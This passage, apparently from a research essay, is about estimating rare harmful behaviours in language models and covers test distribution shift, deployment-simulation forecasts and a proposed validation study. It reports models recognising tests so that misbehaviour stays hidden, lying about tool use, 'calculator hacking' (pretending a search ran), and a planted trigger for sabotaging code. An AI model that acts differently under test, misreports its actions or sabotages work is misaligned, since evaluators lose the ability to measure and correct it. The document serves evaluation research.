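An estimate holds only for the prompts it covers, and even an innocuous rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. Forecasts such as those of Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

If no prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use can be at most k times the rate in the test. With k = 1,000, a rate of 10⁻⁹ could rise to 10⁻⁶. This bound is of little use against an attacker who finds one prompt that always causes a failure and sends only that prompt, because the failure rate is then 1, however rare the prompt was in the test.

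This objection applies to every estimate of a rare behavior, even a perfect one. Memorized text can help test whether an estimator is accurate on a given set of prompts, but not whether those are the right prompts. Ordinary traffic also changes. Williams and colleagues found that the typical kind of misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

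### Models that recognize a test

A model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 99.9% of test conversations, a perfect estimator will give a rate of 10⁻⁶. If it recognizes all of them, the rate under test is zero, and taking more samples will not reveal the misbehavior.

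Current models can easily distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 finished conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of standard tests as tests, and 5.38% of real ones. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations.

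Accuracy on memorized text is almost no help in determining whether a model changes its harmful behavior under test, because it has no obvious reason to recite *The Great Gatsby* differently. The best available remedy is to use more realistic prompts. When the model continued real conversations, it classified 5.12% of the results as tests, close to the figure for real use. Realistic prompts remove the obvious signs of a test, but a model could still respond to a cue that the classifier overlooked.

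### Forecasts checked after release

Those continued conversations came from deployment simulation, OpenAI's method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. The method also allows a different kind of test, because an estimate can later be compared with the model's behavior in real use. The researchers sampled recent ChatGPT conversations at random, and a grading model checked the new model's replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tools. After release, the same grader checked the model's replies to real users.

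The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release and revised them afterward, when they had improved the simulation, but before they looked at the real rates. Here are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
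| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

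For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. They beat that assumption on 11 of the 20 categories, and on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is therefore most useful when rates change, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. According to the researchers, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the live product.

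The forecast can match the outcome even if the grader is wrong, because the same grader labels both sets of replies. A constant rate of false alarms would raise both figures and could make them agree better. However, the false alarm rate can't be much higher than the rate at which the grader flagged replies, which was 4.6 per 100,000 for extremism.

OpenAI puts the method's limit at behaviors that occur in about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion queries a day, a behavior at that limit would still occur 5,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating rarer behaviors by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. Researchers could use memorized text to test whether such a correction works at probabilities of 10⁻⁸, where deployment simulation has no true values to check the estimates against.

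### How the tests compare

| Test | Realism | Rarest events with a usable reference | Certainty of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized passages | Low | Far below 10⁻⁹ | Exact for one string, apart from rounding |
| A chosen token appearing in an output | Low | About 10⁻⁹ | Standard error of about 1% |
| Billions of samples from a tiny model | Low | About 10⁻⁹ | Standard error of nearly 50% for the rarest |
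| 10,000 samples per harmful request | High for single answers | About 10⁻⁴ | Sampling error and judge error |
| Planted behavior | Medium | As rare as the tester makes the trigger | Depends on measuring the response to the trigger |
| Forecast compared with real use | Highest | About 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Sampling error and a shared grader |

Token events, unlike single passages, can occur in a vast number of ways, but testing them takes so much compute that it is limited to small models. Yang and colleagues needed about 25 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 sequences, for their single-token tests.

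Planted behaviors would resemble harmful behavior more closely than memorized text does. A tester could train a model to sabotage code whenever a prompt mentions a certain fictional company. If the model sabotages code in 90% of those cases and the name appears in one prompt in a million, the planted behavior adds 9 × 10⁻⁷ to the overall rate of sabotage. However, a deliberately planted fault may be simpler than one that arose by itself, and so easier for an estimator to find.

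### A study of whether accuracy transfers

No published study appears to have scored the same estimators on both memorized passages and harmful behavior. There is some reason to doubt that the estimators would rank the same on both, because their ranking can change even within a single test. In Wu and Hilton's test, one search method did better on strings of hexadecimal digits and the other did better on Spanish words.

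A direct test could work as follows:

1. Choose an open model that follows instructions and has public training data, and use it for both halves of the study.
2. Choose the estimators and publish their settings in advance. Candidates include direct sampling, Angell and colleagues' shifted model, Yang and colleagues' trained proposal, the weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, and Markov chain sampling.
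3. Select 100 harmful requests whose chance of a harmful answer seems to lie between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², then draw a million new outputs for each. The fresh sample matters because requests that scored high by luck would otherwise distort the reference. At 10⁻⁴, a million outputs give about 100 hits and a standard error of 10%.
4. Select memorized events in the same range, some with a single string and some with hundreds of continuations. Match them to the harmful answers as closely as possible in length and in how evenly the improbability is spread.
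5. Run every estimator on both sets with the same computing budget, and compare the size and direction of its errors.
6. Score the harm estimates against the rate at which the judge flags outputs, and have people check a random sample of flags. This keeps the estimator's errors separate from the judge's.

The half of the test that covers harmful behavior requires 100 million outputs, about 32 times as many as Angell and colleagues drew for each model. That takes a lot of compute but is possible with a small model and short answers.

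The estimators should also get comparable information in both halves. Yang and colleagues excluded Angell and colleagues' method from their comparison because it needs examples of the behavior, which are hard to get when the behavior is very rare. In the memorized half, the examples should come from passages other than the target.

Six estimators can be ranked in 720 ways, so a close match between the two halves would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the rankings could match despite large errors, so the study should also test whether a method's error on memorized text predicts its error on harm better than assuming that every method has the average error. If only the events with many continuations passed this test, later studies could drop the single strings.

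Even a clear success would apply only to probabilities large enough to measure by brute force. The researchers could check whether errors grow at the same pace in both halves as events become rarer, but they would still have to assume that the pattern holds for harmful behavior from 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁸. A large developer could eventually test that assumption with data from real use. At a billion queries a day, a behavior with a probability of 10⁻⁸ occurs about ten times daily. But to find those ten cases without reading thousands of false alarms, the developer would need a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one harmless output in 100 million.
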